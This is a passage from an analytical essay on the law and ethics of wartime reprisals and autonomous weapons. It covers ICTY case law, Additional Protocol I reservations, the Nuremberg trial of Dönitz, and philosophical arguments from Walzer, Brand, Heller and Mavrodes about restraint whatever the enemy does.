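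Before a state takes a reprisal, its enemy must have committed a serious violation of the law of armed conflict. Starting the war isn't enough, because a separate body of law governs when states may use force. In the Kordić case, quoted by Case Matrix Network, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) judged attacks on civilians and held that it was irrelevant who had used force first. *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, by Shane Darcy, likewise distinguishes belligerent reprisals from armed reprisals in peacetime, which fall under the law on resorting to force. Outside war, the lawful remedy is a countermeasure, which may not involve force. The victim must also check its facts. The Pentagon's manual calls for a careful inquiry, because a bombardment that kills civilians may have been a reasonable mistake, or lawful given the importance of the target.

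A reprisal must aim to make the enemy comply with the law, which rules out revenge and punishment. A government's motives are hard to prove, so courts look at how it behaved. In 1946, a Norwegian court trying three Germans explained that a reprisal is meant to change the adversary's conduct, so it must be public and announced as a reprisal.

Before acting, the victim has to try everything else that might work. It can protest, demand that the enemy stop, or turn to retorsion, meaning an unfriendly but lawful act such as an embargo. If these fail, it must issue a formal warning and give the enemy time to heed it.

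The reprisal must also be proportionate to the enemy's violation, whereas the ordinary rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage. After a clash in 1914 at Naulilaa, a Portuguese post in Angola, Germany attacked Portuguese positions there in six acts. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1928 that these were out of all proportion to the incident and that Germany had made no prior demand. The Pentagon's manual says that identical reprisals are the easiest to justify, since nobody has to compare unlike harms, but the law doesn't require them. Crimes of War distinguishes reprisals "in kind", which violate the same rule or a closely related one, from those that violate an unrelated rule. The preference for identical responses is about as close as the law comes to accepting "they do it, so we may", and it only helps to settle how much a state may do once it has met the other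 conditions.

Governments, not officers in the field, have to make the decision. British commanders must ask the Ministry of Defence, which needs clearance from the Cabinet. A brigade commander who retaliates without this approval is therefore breaking the law, even if the response matches what the enemy did.

Finally, a reprisal must end when the enemy complies. The right to carry one out may be gone in a week, so it is a poor basis for buying weapons such as drones, which may stay in service for twenty years.

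### Who and what is off limits

Over the twentieth century, treaties removed most of the possible targets:

| Protected from reprisals | Treaty | States bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | 1929 Geneva Convention, then the Third Geneva Convention (1949) | All |
| Wounded, sick and shipwrecked soldiers; medical staff and chaplains; hospitals and hospital ships | First and Second Geneva Conventions (1949) | All |
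| Civilians in occupied territory or otherwise in the enemy's hands, and their property | Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) | All |
| Cultural property | Hague Convention (1954) | Its parties |
| Any civilian or civilian object, if the weapon is a mine, booby-trap or similar device | CCW mines protocol, as amended in 1996 | Its parties, including the United States |
| All civilians and civilian objects; monuments and places of worship; food and water supplies; the natural environment; dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | Additional Protocol I (1977) | 174 states |

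The change in the last row made the biggest difference. Until 1977, on the usual reading of the law, a state could still retaliate against civilians in the enemy's own towns. For parties to the Protocol, the only remaining targets for reprisal are enemy forces and other military objectives, which a state may attack anyway. Moir concludes that a lawful reprisal can now consist only of attacking them with a lawful weapon used in an unlawful manner, or with a weapon that is normally unlawful. Even then, a state may not use a weapon that a treaty bans under all circumstances, such as chemical weapons.

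### The states that kept the right

Of the 94 states that took part in the 1977 vote on the article protecting civilians, 77 supported it, 16 abstained and only France voted against. But the Protocol binds a party only in wars against other parties, or against a state that agrees to apply it. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have never joined. Any state fighting one of them has to ask whether customary law also bans reprisals against civilians.

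Britain joined the Protocol in 1998 with a reservation. If an enemy makes "serious and deliberate attacks" on civilians or civilian objects, Britain regards itself as entitled to take measures that the Protocol would otherwise prohibit. The reservation repeats most of the conditions above. Britain may act only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning and the highest level of government has made the decision. Its measures may not be disproportionate, continue once the violations end, or include anything the 1949 Geneva Conventions forbid.

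France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations. Germany and Italy, for example, said they would react to serious violations "with all means admissible under international law". This wording doesn't resolve the dispute, which is over whether international law allows reprisals against civilians. Egypt has since called the ban on such reprisals absolute and part of customary law, and Germany appears to accept it too. Under the French military's 2022 manual, civilians must never be the object of reprisals, yet in the same period France told the UN's International Law Commission that a related ban, on reprisals against the environment, was not customary law in wars between states.

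The United States has consistently declined to accept a complete ban on reprisals against civilians. Its 1999 naval handbook left open the possibility of reprisals against enemy civilians outside occupied territory, though an annotation called them inappropriate in most circumstances. In 2007 it cast the only vote against a UN General Assembly resolution which recalled that civilians may not be attacked, "including by way of reprisal".

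Moir argues that customary law more likely than not bans reprisals against civilians, but that the ban doesn't bind Britain or the United States. A state that openly objects to a customary rule while it is forming, and keeps objecting, can be exempt from it as a "persistent objector". The ICRC finds it difficult to say either that the ban has become customary law or that a right to such reprisals survives.

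Moir's case is fairly persuasive on what governments say. Practice is harder to use as evidence, because a state that never bombs towns in reprisal may hold back for reasons unrelated to law. Moir also quotes the lawyer Theodor Meron, who remarked that acceptance of humanitarian principles by states at peace counts for less than acceptance by states at war. Several of the states outside the Protocol fight often, and Israel told the Commission in 2022 that the Protocol's reprisal rules are not customary law. Still, any government other than the British or American would have a very weak legal case for shelling a town in reprisal, and even those two would have to meet all the conditions.

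### What the Yugoslavia tribunal decided

On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat soldiers attacked the village of Ahmići, killing Muslim civilians and burning their homes. Prosecutors charged six men. Their defence suggested that the attacks were somehow justifiable because Muslims were doing the same to Croats. ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a judgment by three judges under Antonio Cassese, rejected this outright. An extract, ICTY's *Charges* (2000), gives their reasoning. Most of the law of armed conflict, they held, is not an exchange of promises between two enemies. Each state owes these duties to the international community as a whole, so an enemy's breach can't cancel them. (Appeals judges later acquitted three of the defendants for reasons that had nothing to do with reprisals.)

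The judges then held that customary law bans reprisals against civilians even in combat zones. They admitted that they could not find consistent state practice to support this, and relied instead on the Martens clause, a provision in many treaties on war that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. They reasoned that, under the clause's influence, a strong enough shared belief that something is unlawful can create a rule even where there is little state practice. As evidence of that belief, they cited a 1970 General Assembly resolution, the large number of states that had ratified Additional Protocol I, and an ICRC memorandum on the Iran–Iraq war.

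Critics have attacked nearly every step. The judges didn't need to decide the point, since Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the Protocol, and Greenwood adds that the Fourth Geneva Convention already protected the villagers because they were in Croat hands. Ratifying a treaty doesn't show that a state thought it was already bound by the treaty's rules. The ICRC is not a state, so its appeals don't make customary law. Britain's military manual says the ruling "flies in the face of most of the state practice that exists". *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, and the ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* faults the judges' method because they argued that the rule was valid when their job was to find out whether states had adopted it.

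The judges also answered the argument that reprisals are needed because war has no police. Reprisals had some justification, they wrote, when they were practically the only way to make an enemy obey the law, but war crimes trials were now "beginning to prove fairly efficacious". That was an optimistic view in 2000. Moir, who supports the ban, concedes that recent wars may not provide compelling evidence for it. If the judges were too optimistic, the old argument for reprisals regains some force, but it still doesn't justify harming the villagers for the failings of international courts.

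A better argument in the judgment concerns civil wars. Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions, which covers civil wars, requires humane treatment "in all circumstances" for people taking no active part in the fighting and prohibits violence against them "at any time and in any place whatsoever". The judges thought it would be absurd to forbid reprisals against civilians in civil wars but permit them in wars between states. Critics answer that the article never mentions reprisals and may protect only people the enemy already holds. Greenwood finds the argument attractive but sees less support for it in what states do. The ICRC has found "insufficient evidence" that a lawful right of reprisal ever existed in civil wars. If rebels acquired armed drones, the government fighting them would therefore struggle to justify anything it did as a reprisal.

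The tribunal dealt with reprisals again in the case of Milan Martić, leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia. His forces fired Orkan rockets into Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995, killing seven people and injuring 214. IWPR's *Serb Rebel Leader in Croatia Gets 35 Years* reports that on 5 May he told a radio interviewer he had given the order himself "as retaliation" for a Croatian offensive. His lawyers argued that the shelling was a lawful reprisal.

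ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), which confirmed the charges while Martić was still at large, held that nothing could legitimise an attack on civilians, even as a proportionate response to a similar attack. The trial judges in 2007 ruled on narrower grounds. They assumed for the sake of argument that Croatia had committed serious violations, but found that the shelling still failed the conditions for a reprisal. It was not a last resort, because peace talks were still going on, and nobody had issued a formal warning. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats the 2007 judgment as confirming the customary ban. But the trial judges wrote only that reprisals must respect the protection of civilians "to the extent possible", which is an odd qualification for an absolute ban. The appeals judges did call the prohibition on attacking civilians absolute in 2008, and rejected the idea that one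 side's obligations shrink because the other side ignores its own.

The findings about the rocket matter just as much for autonomous weapons. The Orkan was unguided and carried up to 288 bomblets. Fired from about 50 kilometres away, it could miss by roughly a kilometre in any direction. Martić's lawyers pointed to military targets in Zagreb, including the defence ministry and the airport. The judges held that these were irrelevant because the rocket could hit them only by luck. They found that Martić had wilfully made the population the object of attack, since he knew what the rocket would do in a crowded city.

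### "You too" at Nuremberg

A reprisal is meant to press the enemy to obey the law in future. A defendant who raises the *tu quoque* defence points instead to the enemy's past breaches, without claiming to have acted to change the enemy's conduct. The tribunal in *Kupreškić* said that this defence has no place in the modern law of armed conflict.

People who disagree often cite the Nuremberg trial of Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. A 1936 protocol required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Dönitz had ordered his crews to sink neutral ships without warning in certain zones and not to rescue survivors. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the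 Pacific from its first day at war.

Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* calls this the only case in which the tribunal accepted a *tu quoque* defence, but its own quotation from Kranzbühler suggests otherwise. He argued that the Americans had read the submarine rules as the Germans had, so the German reading was probably correct, which would make both Dönitz and Nimitz innocent. He told the court that he in no way wished to prove that the US Navy had broken international law.

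Kranzbühler was less careful in his closing speech in July 1946, and came much closer to arguing "you too". According to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, he argued that the Allies, too, thought a measure that could decide the war was justified even if it contradicted existing law, and he offered the atomic bombing of Japanese cities as proof.

The judges did not fully accept either argument. They declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on British merchant ships, which were armed, but found that sinking neutral ships without warning and failing to rescue survivors had violated the protocol. They reasoned that a submarine that can't rescue a ship's crew must let the ship go. But they said that Dönitz's sentence was not based on these breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and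 Norway. He received ten years for his other crimes.

So Allied conduct affected the punishment but not the finding of guilt. That may have been fair, since it would look bad for the victors to jail a man for doing what their own admirals did, but it does not give future commanders permission to do the same.

Kranzbühler's first argument is more useful to someone defending autonomous weapons. Where the law is unclear, what several states do and openly defend as lawful is some evidence of what the rules mean. If many armies came to use weapons like the Harpy and explained how they verified targets, a state could fairly cite their practice as evidence of how much verification the law requires. This argument works only if the other armies were acting lawfully, so a speaker can't combine it with an accusation that they were committing crimes.

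### When an enemy breaks a treaty

Under most treaties, one party's breach can free others from some of their obligations to it. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. For instance, if a neighbour stops honouring a fishing agreement, a state may keep the neighbour's boats out of its own waters.

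Article 60(5) makes an exception for the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially provisions that prohibit reprisals against them, because the people who benefit from such rules aren't the ones who break them. A state that stopped protecting prisoners of war because its enemy had mistreated some would be denying the treaty's benefits to captured soldiers, who may never have harmed anyone. The 1996 *Martić* decision and the *Kupreškić* judgment both cite the article as a sign that these duties don't depend on the enemy's conduct.

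But states can write reciprocity into a treaty's terms, as many did with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations. Under these, the Protocol typically bound them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, violated it. The United States joined in 1975 and kept a similar right for gas, but not for germ weapons. For these states, the reservations turned a ban on use into a ban on first use.

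A government relying on one of these reservations faces fewer legal conditions than one carrying out a reprisal. Once the enemy uses gas, the Protocol no longer binds the government towards that enemy, so its own use of gas doesn't breach the Protocol and needs no excuse under it. It need not warn anyone, try other remedies, or keep its response in proportion to the first attack. Other rules still apply, so it couldn't aim the gas at civilians who are protected by a different treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, removed this option for its parties. They undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and the Convention allows no reservations to its articles.

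### A worked case: autonomous munitions hit a town

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and both are parties to Additional Protocol I without reservations. A launches sixty autonomous munitions at one of B's towns. Their software is supposed to find self-propelled guns, but it also targets delivery vans, a bus and a row of market stalls. The strike kills forty civilians. B has the same munition in storage, and its generals want to use it.

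B could use the weapon against A's artillery in open country. No treaty specifically bans the weapon, so B may do this if it can comply with the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. B could lawfully have done the same the day before A's attack, so A's crime adds nothing to its legal position. If B had held back as a matter of policy, it may drop that policy, which amounts at most to retorsion.

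A's attack may even weaken B's case for using the same munition, because B has just seen it misidentify a bus as a gun. If the fault lay in how A used it, in a crowded town with a badly chosen target library, B may be able to use it lawfully where there are no buses. If the software makes the same error everywhere, B now has good evidence that its own stock is unfit for use near civilians.

Suppose B instead wants to launch sixty munitions at one of A's towns. Article 51(6) of the Protocol forbids attacks on civilians by way of reprisal, so this attack would be unlawful even if B gave a warning or carefully counted the dead. B might say it was aiming at a barracks in the town, but that defence is risky after *Martić*. If B knows that the munition can't reliably distinguish the barracks from the surrounding houses, a court may infer from the choice of weapon that B was attacking the population.

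The answer would be less certain if A had never joined the Protocol, because B would have to rely on customary law. If B were Britain, it could invoke its reservation, but it would have trouble meeting the conditions with this weapon.

The reservation covers only "serious and deliberate" attacks, and A will say that its software made a mistake. B can't examine the software or the orders that A's officers gave it. Wreckage might help show intent, and so would a second strike after B had complained, but a single night's attack proves little. B must then keep its response in proportion to forty deaths. If its munitions choose their own targets, B can't know even roughly how many people they will kill. B must also stop once A complies. A munition that circles for hours may still be in the air when A announces that it has withdrawn the weapon, and B can call it back only if it has a radio link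 that A hasn't jammed. A system built to retaliate automatically would fail before these questions arose, because no government would have decided on the particular reprisal.

Setting aside the artillery park and the town, B has few options for a reprisal. It could attack A's soldiers in a way that would normally be illegal. But it couldn't lawfully target the wounded or prisoners, whom the Geneva Conventions protect from reprisals, so a munition that can't recognise a wounded man is a poor choice here too. B might instead use a weapon that is normally forbidden. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans their use without mentioning reprisals, so B could at least argue for using them against A's troops after a warning and a decision by its government. But B's generals asked for autonomous munitions, which no treaty specifically prohibits, so there is no specific ban for a reprisal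 to set aside.

### How a treaty would change the answer

A treaty on autonomous weapons could give B a use for the right of reprisal that it does not have today. Suppose states adopted the ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person, and said nothing about reprisals. If A then used such a weapon, B could claim that using one against A's soldiers was a lawful reprisal, provided it met the conditions for reprisals. The ICTY noted in *Kupreškić* that even before 1977, some states had confined reprisals to the use of prohibited weapons against enemy forces.

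Negotiators could prevent that by using the Chemical Weapons Convention's words, "never under any circumstances", so that the ban would survive an enemy's breach. They could also rule out reprisals only against civilians. The amended mines protocol in the table above forbids directing mines and booby-traps at civilians "either in offence, defence or by way of reprisals", but that sentence doesn't cover enemy soldiers. The United States accepted this wording even though it rejects a general ban on reprisals against civilians, so a similar clause on autonomous weapons might be achievable. Britain accepted it too, but with a statement that applied its declarations on Additional Protocol I, so the wording alone won't bind a state that attaches its own conditions. A treaty can rule out such conditions by prohibiting reservations.

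If the treaty allowed reservations like those of 1925, first use by A, or perhaps by any of its allies, would release B from it altogether. This would be dangerous because states still disagree about how to define these weapons. If a single drone lost its link and picked a new target, that might count as a violation, which would free every state at war with the drone's owner to use autonomous weapons that target people.

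Whether A had joined the treaty would also matter, because under the general terms of the CCW, a protocol applies between the states that have accepted it. If A stayed out, a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind B in a war against A unless A agreed to apply it. B would still have to follow the ordinary law of armed conflict, which protects the civilians in A's town.

A ban on owning the weapons, with inspections and limits on numbers, might look more like arms control than the protection of people. B could then argue that Article 60(5) doesn't cover it, and suspend the treaty once A was caught building a fleet. A ban on using the weapons against people would be much harder to escape. Negotiators who wanted both bans could write them as separate obligations, so that a state released from the ban on ownership would still have to obey the ban on use. They would also have to decide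 how a state could leave the treaty. Under the landmine treaty, a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the fighting ends.

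## The case for restraint whatever the enemy does

Many people think that some limits on war don't depend on treaties, which a state can leave, or on what an enemy does. Under Rule 140 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the duty to respect the law of armed conflict does not depend on reciprocity. The Stop Killer Robots campaign holds that machines must not take human life, whatever military advantage they bring. More than 200 organisations supported the campaign when Kevin Jon Heller (2023) wrote *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

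People who hold this view give several reasons for it, and the reasons don't all protect the same people.

### Civilians, promises and machines

One reason for restraint is the familiar objection that reprisals harm people who did nothing wrong. As Walzer (1977) writes in *Just and Unjust Wars*, "the new crime has a new victim, who is not the original criminal". This reasoning protects civilians and extends easily to prisoners and the wounded, but it doesn't protect an armed soldier at the front.

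States have also promised restraint. The first article of all four Geneva Conventions commits them to respect the conventions "in all circumstances". The ICRC's 1952 commentary reads this as a commitment each state makes before the world, rather than a bargain with its enemies. Additional Protocol I repeats the phrase and adds that one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. But the promise only preserves existing duties, and none of these treaties mentions autonomous weapons. Under it, the minister may not shoot prisoners in response to the neighbour shooting some, but whether the minister may buy the drones remains unsettled.

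The campaign itself argues that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate than a human. The philosophical background includes *War and Massacre* (Nagel 1972), which argued that some restrictions on war are "neither arbitrary nor merely conventional". On Nagel's account, even someone who means to kill an enemy has to treat that enemy as a person. If a machine can't do this, letting it decide to kill is wrong in itself, whoever does it first. Amodei's question about answering war crimes with war crimes relies on the same idea.

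An army whose drones never mistook a farmer for a soldier, and always spared the wounded, would respect both the farmer's rights and the promise made in the Geneva Conventions. The only remaining objection to those drones shooting an armed man in a trench would be that machines should not decide whom to kill. Anyone who wants to ban even reliable autonomous weapons, whatever the enemy does, has to rely on that objection.

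### Walzer on reprisals

In August 1944, French partisans at Annecy learned that the Germans had executed 80 captured partisans and would soon execute more. The partisans decided to shoot 80 German prisoners in return. The Red Cross won a delay and asked the Germans to treat captured partisans as prisoners of war. After six days without an answer, the partisans shot the 80 prisoners. Apparently the Germans executed no partisans after that, though Walzer notes that the German army was hard-pressed and had other things to consider.

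Walzer calls the partisans' shooting of their prisoners murder, though few reprisals are more sympathetic. The prisoners were helpless, and he assumes that they were ordinary soldiers who had made no criminal decisions. Any who had made such decisions deserved a trial. He also thinks the partisans had other options. They could have published the names of the Germans they meant to prosecute, or raided the prisons where the Germans held their comrades. He admits that a raid, unlike shooting prisoners, would have risked partisans' lives, and says that if it failed they could only try again. In a footnote he asks why people in this position don't hide the prisoners and falsely announce their deaths, since war permits deceit, but he found no one who had tried it.

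Walzer grants that "they did it first" has some moral weight. He considers the Germans guiltier than the French because the Germans broke the rule to gain an advantage, while the French broke it to restore it. But he concludes that all reprisals against innocent people are wrong, including those against civilians in enemy towns, whom the law still left unprotected.

He takes a different view of rules about how soldiers may kill each other. He thinks Churchill was right to warn Germany that Britain would use gas if Germany did. Because soldiers are already legitimate targets, he argues, the ban on gassing them is "legally established, but it is not morally required". In his view, a state may break the ban in response to an enemy's violation, provided the response is proportionate and aims to restore the ban.

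Walzer's reasoning is a problem for opponents of autonomous weapons. A ban on drones that hunt soldiers would protect soldiers from one way of being killed, much as the gas ban does. If the neighbour broke such a ban, the minister could, by Walzer's reasoning, respond with similar drones, provided they struck only soldiers and the purpose was to restore the ban. An opponent who rejects this conclusion has to show that using an autonomous weapon against a soldier wrongs him in a way that using gas does not.

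### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows one exception even to the protection of civilians, which he calls "supreme emergency", a phrase of Churchill's. The danger must be imminent and extreme, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. A lost province or a humiliating peace would not qualify. The state must have no other way of fighting that has a reasonable chance of success. Its leaders must also have studied the evidence and looked for alternatives, because they are about to commit a definite crime in the hope of preventing a far greater evil.

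Walzer writes that supreme emergencies "are not generated by the particular crimes of our enemies". An enemy that bombs cities creates one only if it is also close to winning and its victory would bring something like Nazi rule.

Walzer thinks Britain met the test for about two years after the fall of France in 1940. Bombers were its only means of attacking Germany, and they could not aim at anything much smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that, among planes that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill said that other possibilities had opened. But the bombing grew. It killed about 300,000 Germans in all, and Walzer thinks the large majority of the civilians among them died after the justification had lapsed.

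The phrase was open to abuse from the start. Churchill used it in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, months before Britain faced such a danger. British leaders also defended the bombing of cities as a reprisal that the public wanted. In a 1941 poll that Walzer cites, 45 percent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in rural northern areas that German bombers had barely touched. This is some evidence against Greenwood's view that the public won't accept restraint while being bombed.

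Critics complain that Walzer's supreme emergency exception contradicts his own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends it as narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the harder question of whether an enemy could invoke it too. It is difficult to see how to prevent this, since each government judges its own emergency and most regard their own defeat as grave.

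The exception gives the minister's case little support. In March 2022, with Russian columns outside Kyiv, Ukraine could fairly have said that it faced a close and grave danger, but it had other means of fighting, and they worked. The imminence condition is also hard to apply to procurement, because a state facing defeat within weeks can't start designing a drone. A planner could reply that the state should build the drones early and keep them for an emergency. That argument would justify stockpiling them, but the state would still have to meet the whole test before using them against civilians.

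### Brand's argument from reciprocity

*Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (Joshua Brand, 2023) argues from reciprocity for a ban on autonomous weapons that would hold however good the machines became. Most people who invoke reciprocity in war use it to argue that something is permitted.

Brand argues that the rules on how to fight derive from Kant's principle that people must treat one another as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Brand then draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that a duty has authority only if it binds everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that a soldier not shoot, but must accept that the soldier could demand the same if they changed places. People can change places only if they are the same kind of being, a condition Brand calls "constitutive symmetry". A machine isn't concerned with its own death as a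 human is, so it can't change places with anyone. Brand concludes that a machine can never be bound by the duties of war, and so can't take a combatant's place.

Earlier critics such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow objected that machines can't recognise the worth of the person they attack. Brand points out that better machines might overcome this objection, but a concern with mortality is harder to engineer.

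The weak point in Brand's argument is the assumption that the machine must be able to change places with the person it attacks. A commander launches the drone, and the commander can change places with that person. Commanders are mortal, and if the neighbour has the same drones, they face a real risk of the same attack. Brand's argument works only if the drone takes over the role of a soldier, because if it is a tool, its inability to care about death matters no more than a shell's.

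Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, give a version of the argument that puts the duty on the commander. They argue that under a "martial contract" between combatants, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other humans. An enemy soldier therefore can't pass his permission to kill on to a robot, and a commander who deploys one breaks the contract and disrespects the robot's targets. This also suggests a reply to "they do it", although the three don't give it themselves. An enemy conscript never agreed to face machines, and his generals' decision to use them doesn't amount to his consent.

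It is less clear who set the terms of the contract. If they depend on what soldiers can expect when they enlist, the terms may change as the weapons spread, because someone who joins an army that uses such drones, to fight another that does too, has reason to expect to face them.

### Artillery, torpedoes and remote drones

A simpler, related argument is that soldiers may kill each other because each is in danger from the other, so a machine, which risks nothing, may not kill. But this would also rule out killing by a drone pilot on another continent, or by a bomber crew at 25,000 feet over an enemy without air defences, since they risk almost nothing either. Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, says that this is really an objection to modern war. He also doubts that it is selfish for a state to keep its soldiers out of danger.

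The argument from recognition is a little stronger. A remote pilot can see a figure on a screen and notice raised hands, whereas an artillery crew firing at a map reference sees nobody. Purves and Jenkins had objected that arguments like Brand's would forbid cruise missiles and long-range artillery along with autonomous weapons. Brand replies that banning artillery needn't make war deadlier, and cites a study that attributes the fall in war deaths to smaller-scale fighting and better medical care. This answers only part of the objection, because no army is going to give up its artillery, and an argument that condemns it will persuade very few of the people it is meant for.

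Artillery fits the martial contract better, because a human chooses where the shell goes. Some old naval weapons that Heller describes are harder to reconcile with it. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, searches for any submarine within range once a helicopter drops it. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay on the seabed and fired a torpedo at any submarine it identified by sound as Soviet. Both were built to attack submarines and their crews without a human selecting each target, and few people objected.

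Heller rejects all the arguments against autonomous weapons that appeal to human qualities. Critics say that only humans have morality, suffer for what they do, run risks, or can kill with dignity. He answers that the machine doesn't decide anything, since it carries out targeting rules that people wrote and a commander activated. He also argues that soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and seldom weigh the value of a life, that a person under shellfire can't tell whether a human or a computer picked the target, and that killing someone with a flamethrower isn't dignified even when a human does it. He especially criticizes people who would forbid these weapons even if they killed fewer civilians, though he admits that "there is no way to rebut such arguments" and that people either accept the premises or don't.

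If Heller is right that autonomous weapons will one day comply with the law better than soldiers do, the minister no longer needs a reciprocity argument. Heller thinks the law would then require a state to use them where they would spare civilians. That requirement would apply whether or not the neighbour had such weapons.

### The reply to Heller

In a 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic, scholars and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, deny that critics think humans are good at war. They say the law of armed conflict developed around flawed human beings who can understand what a death is and answer for causing one. A soldier who fires at a treeline to see whether anyone shoots back doesn't know who is there, but does know what it means to hit someone. Even if a machine doesn't decide as a person does, it replaces a person's decision. They think torpedoes and mines are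 poor comparisons, because AI weapons will choose targets from much broader categories and with much more freedom.

Schwarz and Renic's strongest criticism is of Heller's evidence. He supports his claim that machines recognise objects as well as people do by citing a Chinese company's figure of 94.78 percent accuracy at sorting pictures of consumer goods. His evidence that software can spot guns comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither is much evidence of how well such software would work on a muddy street under fire. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will eventually outperform humans "an article of faith".

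But this part of the reply depends on what AI can't yet do, so it weakens as AI improves. Evidence from the battlefield could eventually prove Heller right about accuracy, and critics would then have to rely on the moral argument alone. That argument depends on people exercising judgement in the killings it would still allow. Yet Schwarz and Renic themselves describe operators approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves little time to weigh the value of a life.

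In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon wounded two of its own Rangers. The incident gives Heller a strong example of human error, and Ramos agrees that AI might have caught the contradiction. Ramos still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so the argument is limited to settings that need human judgement and does not claim that killing by machine is wrong everywhere.

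### Mavrodes and the rules of the road

George Mavrodes's "Conventions and the Morality of War" (1975) is the most serious philosophical challenge to unconditional limits. He argued that philosophers had never explained why it is wrong to target civilians. They called civilians innocent, but by "innocent" they seemed to mean only "not fighting". A reluctant conscript may be less to blame for a war than a civilian who cheers it on.

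Mavrodes proposed that civilian immunity is a useful convention. Two countries would lose far fewer people if each sent one champion to settle their quarrel, but a country that sends a champion against an army will lose. Sparing civilians is a more modest convention of the same kind, in which both sides agree to kill only soldiers. Like the rule about driving on the right, it is binding because other people follow it. If the enemy has abandoned it, and killing civilians would advance a just cause without disproportionate harm, someone who "refrains unilaterally" seems to choose "the greater of two evils". The quoted words come from a student's commentary, *In Response to Mavrodes' "Conventions and the Morality of War"* (Frazier, 2006).

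Frazier worries that this leaves violence limited only by the destruction the enemy threatens, and that Mavrodes never says how much of an advance would justify killing civilians. The comparison to driving has a deeper problem, because killing a farmer wrongs the farmer whether or not any agreement exists, while driving on the left wrongs nobody until people agree on a side of the road. Nathanson (2010), in *Is noncombatant immunity a "mere" convention?*, like Mavrodes, defends the immunity of civilians because it reduces suffering, but tries to avoid this problem by denying that the line between combatants and civilians is purely conventional.

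Even on Mavrodes's terms, the minister would have to show that the enemy has given up the convention. One massacre doesn't show that, just as one driver on the wrong side of the road doesn't abolish the rule. The minister would also have to show that killing civilians would help to win the war.

Later contract theories of war go further. Burri (2022), in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, discusses Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman's view that the accepted rules of war between states are a morally binding contract that replaces the morality people would otherwise have to follow. This raises the question of what happens when one party breaks the contract.

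In *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), Mark Osiel asks whether it is fair, in the American campaign against terrorism, for one side to fight under stricter rules than the other, and he finds different standards entirely fitting. But he also thinks humanitarian law is right to reject both perfect reciprocity and the total repudiation of reciprocity, though he calls it incoherent about when one breach may answer another. He advises against drawing a bright line between the two positions. Under the old treaty law, for example, many states kept the right to retaliate in kind against gas attacks but gave up any right to do so when prisoners were murdered.

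### Soldiers' lives

*Deontology, consequentialism and reciprocity in contemporary just war thinking* describes an old tension between philosophers, who reason about war from duties, and soldiers, who look at consequences and care a great deal about reciprocity. Soldiers can fairly object that a philosopher who tells an army to hold back whatever the enemy does won't face the danger that follows. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom Heller cites, holds that it is wrong to order people to take lethal risks that aren't needed to achieve some good.

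Whether the risk is justified then depends on what it achieves. If the minister's soldiers attack a village on foot because drones would kill the families in it, the extra danger to the soldiers protects those families. Armies already ask their troops to take such risks, and the families have just as much reason to want that protection when the neighbour is cruel. If instead the two sides are fighting over empty farmland, the drones reliably recognise surrender, and they kill only armed soldiers whom artillery would otherwise try to kill, the minister's troops would die so that enemy troops could be killed by a person instead of a program. To justify those deaths to the troops' families, someone would have to be very sure that killing by machine is a grave wrong in itself.

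That second case assumes a drone better than those now at the front. Where drones can't tell a surrendering man from an armed one, restraint protects people with a strong claim to protection, so it is easier to defend even if some of one's own soldiers die as a result.

### Which rules on autonomy are conventions

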